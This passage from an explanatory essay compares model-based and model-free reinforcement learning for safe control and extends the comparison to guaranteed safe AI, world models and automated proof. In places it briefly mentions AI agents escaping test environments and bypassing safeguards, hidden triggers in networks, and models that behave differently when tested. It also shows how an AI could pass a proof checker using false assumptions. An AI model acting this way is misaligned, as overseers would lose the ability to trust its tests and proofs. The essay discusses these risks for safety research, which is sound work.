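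For a train, the sensible fallback is to brake as hard as possible and stay stopped. This requires only that the brakes slow the train, but unless engineers know how quickly they do so, nobody can guarantee where it will stop. Once the train has stopped, engineers can use the log to write a model that fits the failure and prove a controller safe under that model before the train runs again. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying safely until it can land, which requires a model of flight that is still valid after the others have failed.

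## Data, labour and performance under each design

Models, updates, monitors and fallbacks take work to prepare, and a cautious model makes the machine slower. Learning from data alone avoids some of this work, but it needs more experience and often a simulator to provide it.

### Data for finite problems

The clearest comparison covers environments with S states and A actions, where the learner can sample the next state for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ, a policy's value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The learner must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every state.

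A model-based learner samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, and computes the best policy for the estimated model. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, Chen and colleagues show that it needs

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, which is the best possible rate.

Q-learning, the standard model-free method, stores one number Q(s, a) for each pair. After each sample it changes that number to

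(1 − η)Q(s, a) + η(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where η is a step size and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Its sample requirement has (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)³. Chen and colleagues give an environment with only four states and two actions in which plain Q-learning, with the usual step sizes, can't avoid the fourth power. At γ = 0.99 this is a factor of 100. For ε = 1, the model-based learner needs on the order of a million samples per pair and Q-learning 100 million.

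A common explanation for overestimation in Q-learning is that the algorithm takes the maximum of its estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 although the true maximum is 0. Q-learning uses this maximum to update the values of earlier states, which spreads the overestimate to them. With only one action, taking the maximum has no effect and the overestimate disappears.

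Variance reduction removes the factor of 100 without storing a model. The learner uses a batch of samples to compute a reference estimate, then uses later samples to estimate only the difference from it. The proof covers ε ≤ 1. For much larger ε, where the learner has few samples, Chen and colleagues know of no model-free method that reaches the best rate.

Another advantage of a model is that the learner can reuse it. If a railway decides to save energy instead of time, the rewards change but the transition probabilities don't, so a model-based learner can plan again without new data.

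Both of these learners start with no model. Designers who start with a model can need far less data, because they have already excluded most possibilities. Suppose a railway has to decide only between B = 4 and B = 6, and its speed readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, the two models predict 16 and 14 m/s. A single reading is closer to the wrong model's prediction about 16 per cent of the time, but the average of nine independent readings is closer to it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. If B is actually 2, both models are wrong, so the railway will choose a wrong value even with nine readings.

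### Larger problems and linear systems

Most machines have too many states to list in a table. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies environments whose state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Twenty variables with four possible values each give about a trillion states. But if each variable's next value depends on one current variable, 320 probabilities describe an action's effect at a given step.

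They prove that for some environments of this kind, the number of trials a model-based learner needs grows only polynomially with H, the number of steps in a trial. For any model-free learner, as they define the term, the number grows like 2^H, so ten more steps multiply it by about a thousand. With fewer trials than that, there is some environment in the family where the model-free learner has at least a one in three chance of ending up with a policy worse than the best by half the maximum reward.

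Sun and colleagues define a "model-free" learner as one that has access only to the scores that a given set of candidate value functions or policies assigns to the actions in a state, and not to the state itself. It therefore cannot distinguish two states with the same scores, whereas a model-based learner can use every variable and test each candidate transition rule. The paper also notes that a richer set of candidate functions can reveal the state and so avoid the need for exponentially many samples. In a small problem with a full table, the definition doesn't restrict the learner.

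The model-based learner also gets more help from its designers. It receives a set of models that must include the true one, while the model-free learner receives a set of functions that must include the best value function or policy. Including the true model is the stronger requirement. It closely resembles Fulton and Platzer's premise that one model on the list is accurate, but it is stricter, because a model with B anywhere from 4 to 8 can be accurate for safety without being the true model. Therefore, only designers who can describe their environment well can get the exponential saving.

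For linear systems, the gap is smaller but still substantial. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares methods on a standard control problem, in which the machine is linear and the controller should minimise a quadratic function of the state and control inputs. The model-based method estimates the machine's matrices and designs a controller as if the estimates were exact. Policy gradient, the model-free method, adjusts the controller directly in whatever direction seems to reduce the quadratic function.

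Tu and Recht show that, in the limit of many samples, the model-based method needs fewer samples than policy gradient on a simple family of problems, by several factors of the number of state variables and inputs. For a drone with ten state variables and four motors, one factor of each is a 40-fold difference. The gap remains when policy gradient uses common techniques for reducing noise in its estimates. One intuition is that the model-based method learns from how every state variable changed in each transition, while policy gradient learns from the cost, which is a single number.

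### The price of a cautious model

Suppose the train's brakes deliver 8 m/s² but the controller has to allow for 4. A train at 20 m/s must start to slow 50 m before e and takes at least 5 seconds to cover that distance. If B were known to be 8, the controller would hold the train's speed for another 25 m and then brake, which takes 3.75 seconds in all. The caution therefore adds at least 1.25 seconds per stop.

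On other tasks the loss is much larger. The fixed shields of Feng and colleagues reduced the learner's return by about a third or more. Most of that loss came from the shields' incomplete information about the environment, since the adaptive shields recovered the lost return by taking measurements.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter need not reduce performance. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the machine can stay safe forever. An action is safe if every state it can lead to is in Ω*. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one.

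The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter leaves unchanged any policy that takes only safe actions, so the learner can still find the best safe policy. It makes any other policy safe by replacing its unsafe actions, so the resulting policy can't earn more than the best safe one. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy in the real one, provided the filter stays on after training. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind will also converge in the filtered one.

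The machine has to start in Ω*, rewards must be bounded, and neither the transition rule nor the rewards may change over time. The theorem compares the learner with the best policy that never fails, so a policy that risks failure may still earn more. It covers only the reward that the learner eventually reaches, not the time needed to reach it.

A perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet, since for the train it requires the exact value of B. If a filter is built for B = 4 but the brakes deliver 8, it blocks safe actions and the theorem no longer applies. Designers who start from a cautious set of models can approach a perfect filter as data narrow the set, so the theorem gives them a reason to keep narrowing it. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact computation of Ω* for continuous states becomes impractical beyond six state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has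 a trillion points for six variables and 100 trillion for seven.

### When a wrong model gives the right action

Model errors don't reduce performance where they don't affect the choice of action. A kilometre from e, the models with B = 4 and B = 8 both let the train accelerate, so it doesn't matter there which is right.

Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, looks for general conditions under which this happens. The best input u at each moment minimises the Hamiltonian, which adds the immediate cost of u to its effect on future costs. The model and the real machine have different Hamiltonians. If both are convex in u and have the same slope at the input that is best for the model, that input is also best for the machine.

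One of Malikopoulos's examples has the Hamiltonian |u| + au, with u between −1 and 1. Here a summarises how the input affects the future, and the model's value for it may be wrong. For any a between −1 and 1, the best input is u = 0, so a model with a = 0.3 gives the best input for a machine with a = 0.8. The theorem does not cover this pair because the slopes differ, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

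To show that the two controllers agree over a whole run, Malikopoulos also assumes that the model's path coincides with the machine's best path. This assumption is demanding because the paths can coincide only if the model predicts correctly along them, so the model can be wrong only away from that path. The analysis also assumes a deterministic machine whose state the controller observes fully. It limits the inputs but not the states, so a designer who needs x ≤ e still needs a separate safety argument.

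### Violations and reward on the same tasks

In experiments that compare the approaches, methods with a model usually break fewer constraints, but the effect on reward varies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) compared their method, which learns a model from data, with four model-free safe learning methods on four simulated robots. Their method earned competitive rewards with fewer violations. They argue that a learner with a model can foresee violations without first experiencing them.

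The model also helps to set the penalty for a violation. Suppose that once failure has become inevitable, it happens within H steps, and that the machine then stays in the failed state and pays a penalty C at every step. An optimal policy always prefers safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a delay of 10 steps requires a penalty above 0.11, and a delay of 100 steps requires one above 1.73. This replaces guesswork of the kind that defeated the fixed penalties in the experiment with the circling robot.

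The safety theorem assumes that the learner plans for the worst prediction its model allows. Thomas and colleagues found this too conservative in practice and used average predictions instead, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. Their learner also starts by collecting data with a random policy, which does nothing to prevent violations.

More recent tests show a similar pattern. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned-model method in *CAPSULE* (2026) had the fewest violations of all the methods compared. A model-free method that uses a Lagrange multiplier had the most, and it earned more reward because it didn't follow the constraints. Ranking the two by reward alone would put the less safe method first. Safer methods don't always earn less reward, though. Goodall reports that the shielded learner outperformed a range of other safe learning methods on both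 safety and reward.

Tables of final results can also mislead because they omit violations during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tracked several constrained learning methods through training on eight tasks, with ten runs each. On a task with a simulated humanoid robot, every method but one exceeded the cost limit during training, although all met it at the end. The P3O method learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks and had the highest average learning efficiency. However, it also had the most cumulative violation on seven tasks, and its average overshoot on the humanoid task was larger than the limit.

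Oh and colleagues tested their filters on a car-like robot with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. The filter that simulated the consequences of each action before allowing it had no violations in five runs of either task, with 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circling task. Constrained Policy Optimization had the most violations on the goal task and the second most on the circling task. The filtered learner's final reward was at least as high as that of the unfiltered learners. It also learned faster on the circling task, perhaps because the filter kept it from wasting time on attempts that would end at the wall.

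These results don't show that a model-free learner can be safe from its first step. Oh and colleagues trained the filter's fallback policy beforehand by model-free learning, and the violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. The filter also uses a simulator at every step and relies on the designers' knowledge that a stationary car is safe. Several of the other comparisons are uneven for similar reasons. For example, Goodall's shield has a backup controller and an invariant set that the model-free methods it is compared with lack.

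Fewer comparisons start from a proved model. Fulton and Platzer's safe cruise-control policy avoided crashes but seldom kept up with the leading car. The adaptive shield in Feng and colleagues' aircraft task also avoided crashes, with almost no loss of reward.

### A racing drone and its simulator

Drone racing is perhaps the best case for model-free learning. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 m wide, and the drone flew two laps in as little as 16.56 seconds, at up to 100 km/h. It used a single camera and motion sensors, with no outside positioning system.

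A small neural network, with three layers of 64 neurons, sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it with the model-free algorithm PPO, and did not have to write a flight controller or prove anything about one.

But the network learned in a simulator that contained a detailed model of the drone. Bahnam and colleagues list nominal values for 30 physical parameters, including drag and thrust coefficients, motor speed limits and the motors' response time of 0.025 seconds. During training they varied the parameters at random around these values, a technique called domain randomisation. The variation was between 40 and 55 per cent for their most reliable network. For their fastest network, some parameters had narrower ranges, down to 15 per cent.

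A nominal model with a stated range of error for each parameter provides much the same information that Fulton and Platzer ask designers to supply. µlearning uses this information to prove that an action is safe under every remaining model, while the drone's network trains on samples from the range, without a proof of safety. But the network can use a simulator that would be hard to analyse, and it isn't limited to actions proved safe.

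This worked well even where the model was wrong. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the nominal model, sometimes by more than 30 per cent, yet the drone stayed stable. This is good evidence that training over a wide range can make a controller robust to errors outside that range, at least on a course it has practised. A proof would no longer have applied at that point, although the controller it covered might also have kept the drone flying.

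The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it left out errors in the drone's visual estimate of its own position. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 real flights (88.4 per cent). Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to development or hardware problems. The organisers' results list no finishing time for either competitor in the final. The drone also came only third in a race against other drones, because it could not avoid collisions. Racing teams can accept such failures, since a crash means only a lost heat and some repairs, but a railway could not.

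Learning also replaced only part of the system. The Delft drone estimated its position in flight by combining a drone model with the known sizes and shapes of the gates. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes champion-level racing drones as "modular pipelines of classical algorithms", which understates the role of the Delft network, and proposes to replace the pipeline with a single learned system that works from camera images. The proposed system is model-based because it learns a model of the world from simulated experience.

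### Modelling, simulation and testing

The drone's designers did not need a proof, but they still had to estimate the parameters, choose a range for each, and set ten numbers that defined the reward, such as the weight on progress and the penalty for a crash. Different settings produced different behaviour, and during the competition they trained a variety of networks that traded speed against reliability. After a crash or repair, which could shift the camera's angle, they flew the course with one of the safer networks and used the recorded images to correct their estimate of the angle.

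Designers who want a proof need most of the same measurements, and they must also simplify the physics without making the model inaccurate. A simulator can include anything a computer can calculate, such as tables of test data or contact between complicated shapes, but a theorem prover needs equations simple enough to reason about. The designers must then find an invariant, complete the proof and derive the monitors. Mitsch and Platzer's largest proof took 3,350 steps, but automated search finds many of the steps, so the count doesn't show how long people spent on it. AI systems that write proofs should reduce this part of the work further.

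Data-driven methods can avoid the equations, but their designers often have to supply something else. Software can compute the invariant set for Goodall's shield if the backup controller is simple and linear, but it needs a description of the machine. With Thomas and colleagues' method, an engineer only has to say which states count as violations, and the learner works out which other states lead to them. That specification is probably the easiest to write, but the method gives the weakest guarantee.

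A controller certified by trial runs has to be tested again whenever it changes. If a railway spends 300 days certifying a controller this way and then retrains it to save energy, it needs another 300 days of trials. A safety proof for a shield covers whatever the learner does, so the railway can retrain the controller without changing the proof. Oh and colleagues similarly note that one filter serves any number of tasks, as long as the machine's behaviour and the forbidden states stay the same.

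The advantage shifts to the data-only learner when the machine changes in a way the model can't express. Suppose the railway fits brakes that weaken as they heat up. A data-only learner can keep its algorithm and collect new experience, if it can sense the temperature. The designers of the proved controller have to add temperature to the model, find out how quickly the brakes fade, and prove a new invariant. If the braking rate alone had changed, they could have put the new number into the old proof.

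## The same choice for general-purpose AI

A railway that needs a new model of its brakes can measure them. A company that trains a large language model, a neural network that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, has nothing so definite to measure, because the model's environment includes everyone who uses it and whatever they do with its output. Developers train the model on text and then by reinforcement learning, without stating how the world will respond to what it writes. The network may represent a great deal about the world internally, but nobody can yet extract that as a set of equations and check it. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, today's general-purpose models are therefore data-only designs.

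Developers and governments judge the safety of these models mainly by testing them. In October 2026 the UK government promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A few weeks later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It mentions AI agents that escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

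*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why tests cannot provide strong guarantees. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a network, and testers would have no practical way of finding it. Finally, passing every test gives an upper bound on the failure rate only if later inputs resemble those in the tests. That is a poor assumption if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently when it is not.

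### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

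For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving, and the world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's parts and the behaviour of other road users. The AI system that drives the car can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only needs to establish that the network's behaviour, or each output before the car acts on it, is acceptable under the world model.

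Dalrymple and colleagues say that the general architecture is not new, and most of it corresponds closely to Fulton and Platzer's method:

| Initial model plus updates | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| Initial environment model | World model |
| List of candidate models | Set of world models, or a probability distribution over them |
| Safety property, such as x ≤ e | Safety specification |
| Safety proof, checked by KeYmaera X | Proof certificate from the verifier |
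| Controller monitor | Check on each output before it takes effect |
| Model monitor | Run-time check for signs that the world model is wrong |
| Backup policy | Backup system that brings the machine to a safe state |

The central assumption, that the model is accurate, is also much the same. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possible effects.

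Dalrymple and colleagues have no exact counterpart to the updates that Fulton and Platzer's designers prepare in advance. They mostly expect the world model to improve through Bayesian inference, which shifts probability towards the models that best explain the data. A revised world model then needs a new verification. They suggest approving a system for a limited period. If the verifier can't approve it again when the period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

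Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much people can check them. Today's language models are at level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. At level 1, the model is a learned simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. At level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

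### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the obvious objection that the world is too complicated for anyone to write an adequate model of it, and they give three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps under the model is safe in reality with probability at least

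(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million and one decision per second, this is about 92 per cent after a day and 7 per cent after a month. So ε has to be tiny for a long-running system, and somebody has to justify the figure. The reply replaces the question of whether the model is right with the question of how wrong it may be. Designers can answer that question for a train's load but not for the world economy.

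They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. But a plan needs correct predictions only along the path it follows, while a safety proof needs them for every action the system is permitted to take. An accurate model inside a neural network also doesn't help a verifier that can't read it. And an AI system could do serious damage through a plan whose results it predicted badly.

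Their third reply, the most convincing of the three, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. Testing a chatbot, for example, relies on the assumption that future users will resemble the testers. When such an assumption is written down, a regulator can challenge it more easily and a monitor can check it during operation. The assumption may still be false, but people are more likely to find out.

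People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would be a general AI system itself. They propose to specify a set of things a person might do and require safety for all of them, just as a cautious train controller allows for every braking rate from 4 to 8 m/s². This works for a pedestrian, whose running speed is limited, but much less well for a chatbot that gives medical advice. If the model allows for a patient misreading any dose, then almost any advice about medicines can lead to harm, and the verifier may be able to approve only a refusal to answer. To avoid this, the designers have to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, and the guarantee then depends on whether they excluded the right things.

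Biology presents a different problem because the relevant facts are missing. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for what remains unknown. In one of their examples, an AI system screens requests for synthetic DNA and must show that each sequence's risk is below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, and nobody has such a model for sequences in general. They also describe a much more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. It would need little biological knowledge at run time, but the proof would not cover dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

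A specification can fail even when the world model is right, as when a designer forgets that a train's antenna is 5 m behind its nose. "Harm" is far harder to define than a position on a track. Designers can instead test for something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system searching for outputs that pass the test may find harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help by criticising draft specifications or finding cases where two drafts disagree. They also recommend specifying the whole system instead of each part. For example, specifying that a car must not hit a cyclist is much easier than defining what counts as correctly recognising one.

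The proof still covers only the world model. To deal with this, Dalrymple and colleagues rely on run-time monitoring and a backup system. For a car, the backup would rest on weaker assumptions about the road and a shorter list of rules. This design is sound for machines that can stop. But a general-purpose AI agent that sends messages, moves money or publishes code may do all the harm before any evidence against the world model arrives, and nobody can recall a published program. A monitor helps only if the agent's actions are reversible or if each one is small enough to reveal a problem before the next.

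### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director, ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Separate parts of the programme were to build tools for writing models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids.

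Since then ARIA has changed most of this plan. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why the agency cancelled the machine-learning part just before applications closed. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities that ARIA wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this part to the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one reason was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get equally capable AI without one.

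Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. By late 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, and rolling funding was open to teams that build and verify security-critical software. In December, ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the programme as open.

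ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the problem is urgent and feedback is quick. The choice also makes modelling much easier. The rules of a programming language define what a program does, so a model of the software can be almost exact, whereas a model of a train depends on measurements of its brakes. There is good evidence that this kind of verification works. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

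Even here, the proof relies on an environment model, a set of assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. So ARIA's current work could produce strong evidence about verified software without settling whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a general-purpose AI system.

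### World models written by machines

If people can't write a world model by hand, AI might write it for them. One way is to train a neural network to predict what will happen after each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the risks of such learned models and concludes that accurate predictions do not establish safety. A planner that searches through a model's predictions tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so a few errors can matter more than the average error suggests. The survey also notes that people can state the conditions under which a simulator built from physics is valid, while the validity of a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

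Alternatively, a language model can write the world model as a program or a table that people and verifiers can read. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well this works. Five language models were given written descriptions of situations and asked to turn each into a formal game, with its players, states, actions, transition probabilities and what each player can observe. The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games. Each model attempted each of these games three times, which gave 135 results.

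Of these, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which included checks that the program ran and that probabilities summed to 1. Only 28 matched the reference exactly. The comparison covered the first three moves of each game and ignored differences in names and order. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference's structure that a generated model reproduced, and precision is the share of the generated structure that the reference supports.

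| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 14% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 27% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 49% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 45% | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 41% | 6 |

The most common error was adding structure that the reference did not contain. The effect on safety depends on what the language model added. A machine-written model of the train that wrongly allows the brakes to weaken will make the controller overcautious, but if the model includes an emergency brake that the train doesn't have, someone could rely on that brake to prove the train safe. Low coverage is generally more worrying, because a model that omits something the environment can do is inaccurate.

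These figures probably make the language models look worse than they are. Two sound models of the same game can divide its states more or less finely, and the comparison counts this as disagreement. That may be why Llama 3.3, by far the oldest of the five, has the most exact matches and Claude Opus 5 the fewest. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the language models' extended reasoning in this test and counted only first attempts, and newer language models have appeared since. These reservations don't affect the finding that a mechanical audit is nearly useless for detecting a wrong model, since it passed almost everything.

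More open-ended situations have no single correct model to compare with. In one, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed tables, but a member of staff privately says that the venue prefers to separate men and women. Djaffal and colleagues wrote 14 cultural scenarios like this one and ran each with and without the name of the country. For most of the language models, naming the country changed the structure of the generated model, though automated scores for meaning hardly changed. A proof about the robot's behaviour could therefore depend on an assumption that a language model added because the scenario named a country.

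### What "verified" means for a code world model

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec et al., 2026) reports better results where people can state the rules of the environment. A language model receives the rules in plain language and writes a program that computes the next state. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking any declared invariant. A second language model may also review the program.

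In three small simulated worlds, one of them a hospital queue, accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps each without an error. A language model that predicted each step directly got none of the 24 completely right. However long it runs, a correct program avoids the errors that accumulate from step to step in direct prediction.

"Verified" means less here than in Fulton and Platzer's work, because the checks cover a set of test cases and don't prove that the program is correct in any others. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a small language model to write the programs, every program passed the checks, although none was correct in all its branches. If the declared rules are wrong, the program will also reproduce the mistake exactly.

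Schwoebel and colleagues use their worlds mainly to produce training examples, which let them measure the effect of false examples. A language model trained on examples from 128 worlds solved 40 per cent of the problems in 60 new worlds. After training on deliberately corrupted answers, it solved 6 per cent. They call a world with subtly wrong rules a "confidently-wrong teacher". They say the remaining error moves into the specification and perception, the step that turns raw observations into the variables the program uses.

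Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes to let machines revise such models as they go. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. When an agent meets something new, a language model writes a program that describes it, and a verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the agent acts on it, and the new observations start another round. Meanwhile, the system keeps estimating how much the program's predictions differ from reality. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has no data on the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

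This would remove the most restrictive requirement of Fulton and Platzer's method, that designers think of every update beforehand. But an update written after a surprise may fit only what the agent has already seen, and the agent needs a fallback until the new model is ready. Delgrange's loop adds another risk because the language model may revise the specification as well as the program. A robot facing a blocked corridor needs a new route, but it should not be able to obtain a proof by weakening the rule against collisions. People therefore have to decide which parts of the specification a machine may change.

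### Certified updates to a network's parameters

AI developers more often update the network itself than a model of its environment. Retraining on new data changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A change that looks harmless can make the network worse at something it did well before. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to limit such changes. The method computes a connected region of parameter values, all of which provably meet a given specification. If training moves the parameters out of the region, the method moves them back in. The updated network therefore meets the specification whatever data or training algorithm the developers use.

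A controller with two parameters shows the idea. Suppose it commands a braking rate of wv + b at speed v, with w ≥ 0, and the specification requires at least 4 m/s² at every speed from 20 to 30 m/s. The lowest command comes at 20 m/s, so the exact condition is

20w + b ≥ 4.

For a large network, finding the largest such region is intractable, so the method looks for simpler shapes such as boxes. The box with w ≥ 0.15 and b ≥ 1 works because its lowest command at 20 m/s is 20 × 0.15 + 1 = 4. If retraining gives w = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the command at 20 m/s would be only 3.5, so the method raises w to 0.15. Because the box is a simpler shape, it excludes some safe settings, such as w = 0.2 with b = 0.

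The method prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without a guarantee, both in tests on networks that learn a series of tasks and in tests on fine-tuning large pretrained models. It would greatly help developers who often retrain a model, because they would not have to repeat the certification each time.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues change the controller and keep the specification fixed, whereas a verification-preserving model update changes the description of the environment and adjusts the controller and the proof to match. If ice reduces the train's braking to 2 m/s², the network in the example still commands braking of at least 4 m/s², and its certificate remains valid although the train no longer stops in time. More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the outputs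 lead to. The two kinds of update could be combined, using a world model to determine which commands are safe and a certified region to keep the network issuing them after retraining.

### When proofs become cheap

Producing proofs used to take the most work in this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees even for simple software required highly specialised labour. AI is now taking over much of that work. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, November 2026) describes a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

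As with KeYmaera X, people need to trust only the program that checks a proof, not the AI that finds it. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker can be a few hundred lines long. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple says an AI system will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover all cases.

However, the checker verifies only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to write a model of the train and prove that x ≤ e always holds. The system could assume that B is at least 8, or it could choose contradictory starting conditions, such as v = 0 and v ≥ 10. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept the proof even though it applies to no possible train. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people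 have to examine carefully. For the train, this leaves people much less to read, because the model and the safety property take up a few lines and the proof may take up thousands. For a general-purpose AI system, the world model could be far too long for anyone to read, and people would need help from other AI systems to audit it.

Automating the proofs also makes it easier to include an accurate model among the candidates. Designers who had to prove each model safe by hand might stop after one round of updates. With automatic proofs, they could use four rounds and include the 781 models these can produce, some of which combine errors that they would otherwise have left out. AI systems could suggest errors in the model that the designers hadn't considered. Having more candidates would make the controller more cautious, at least until it had ruled most of them out.

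Whether any of those models is accurate is still an empirical question. Engineers can check a model of the train's brakes on ice by using a test track in cold weather. Developers cannot make a comparable measurement of how millions of people will respond to a new AI system before its release, and people's behaviour may change once they start to use it.
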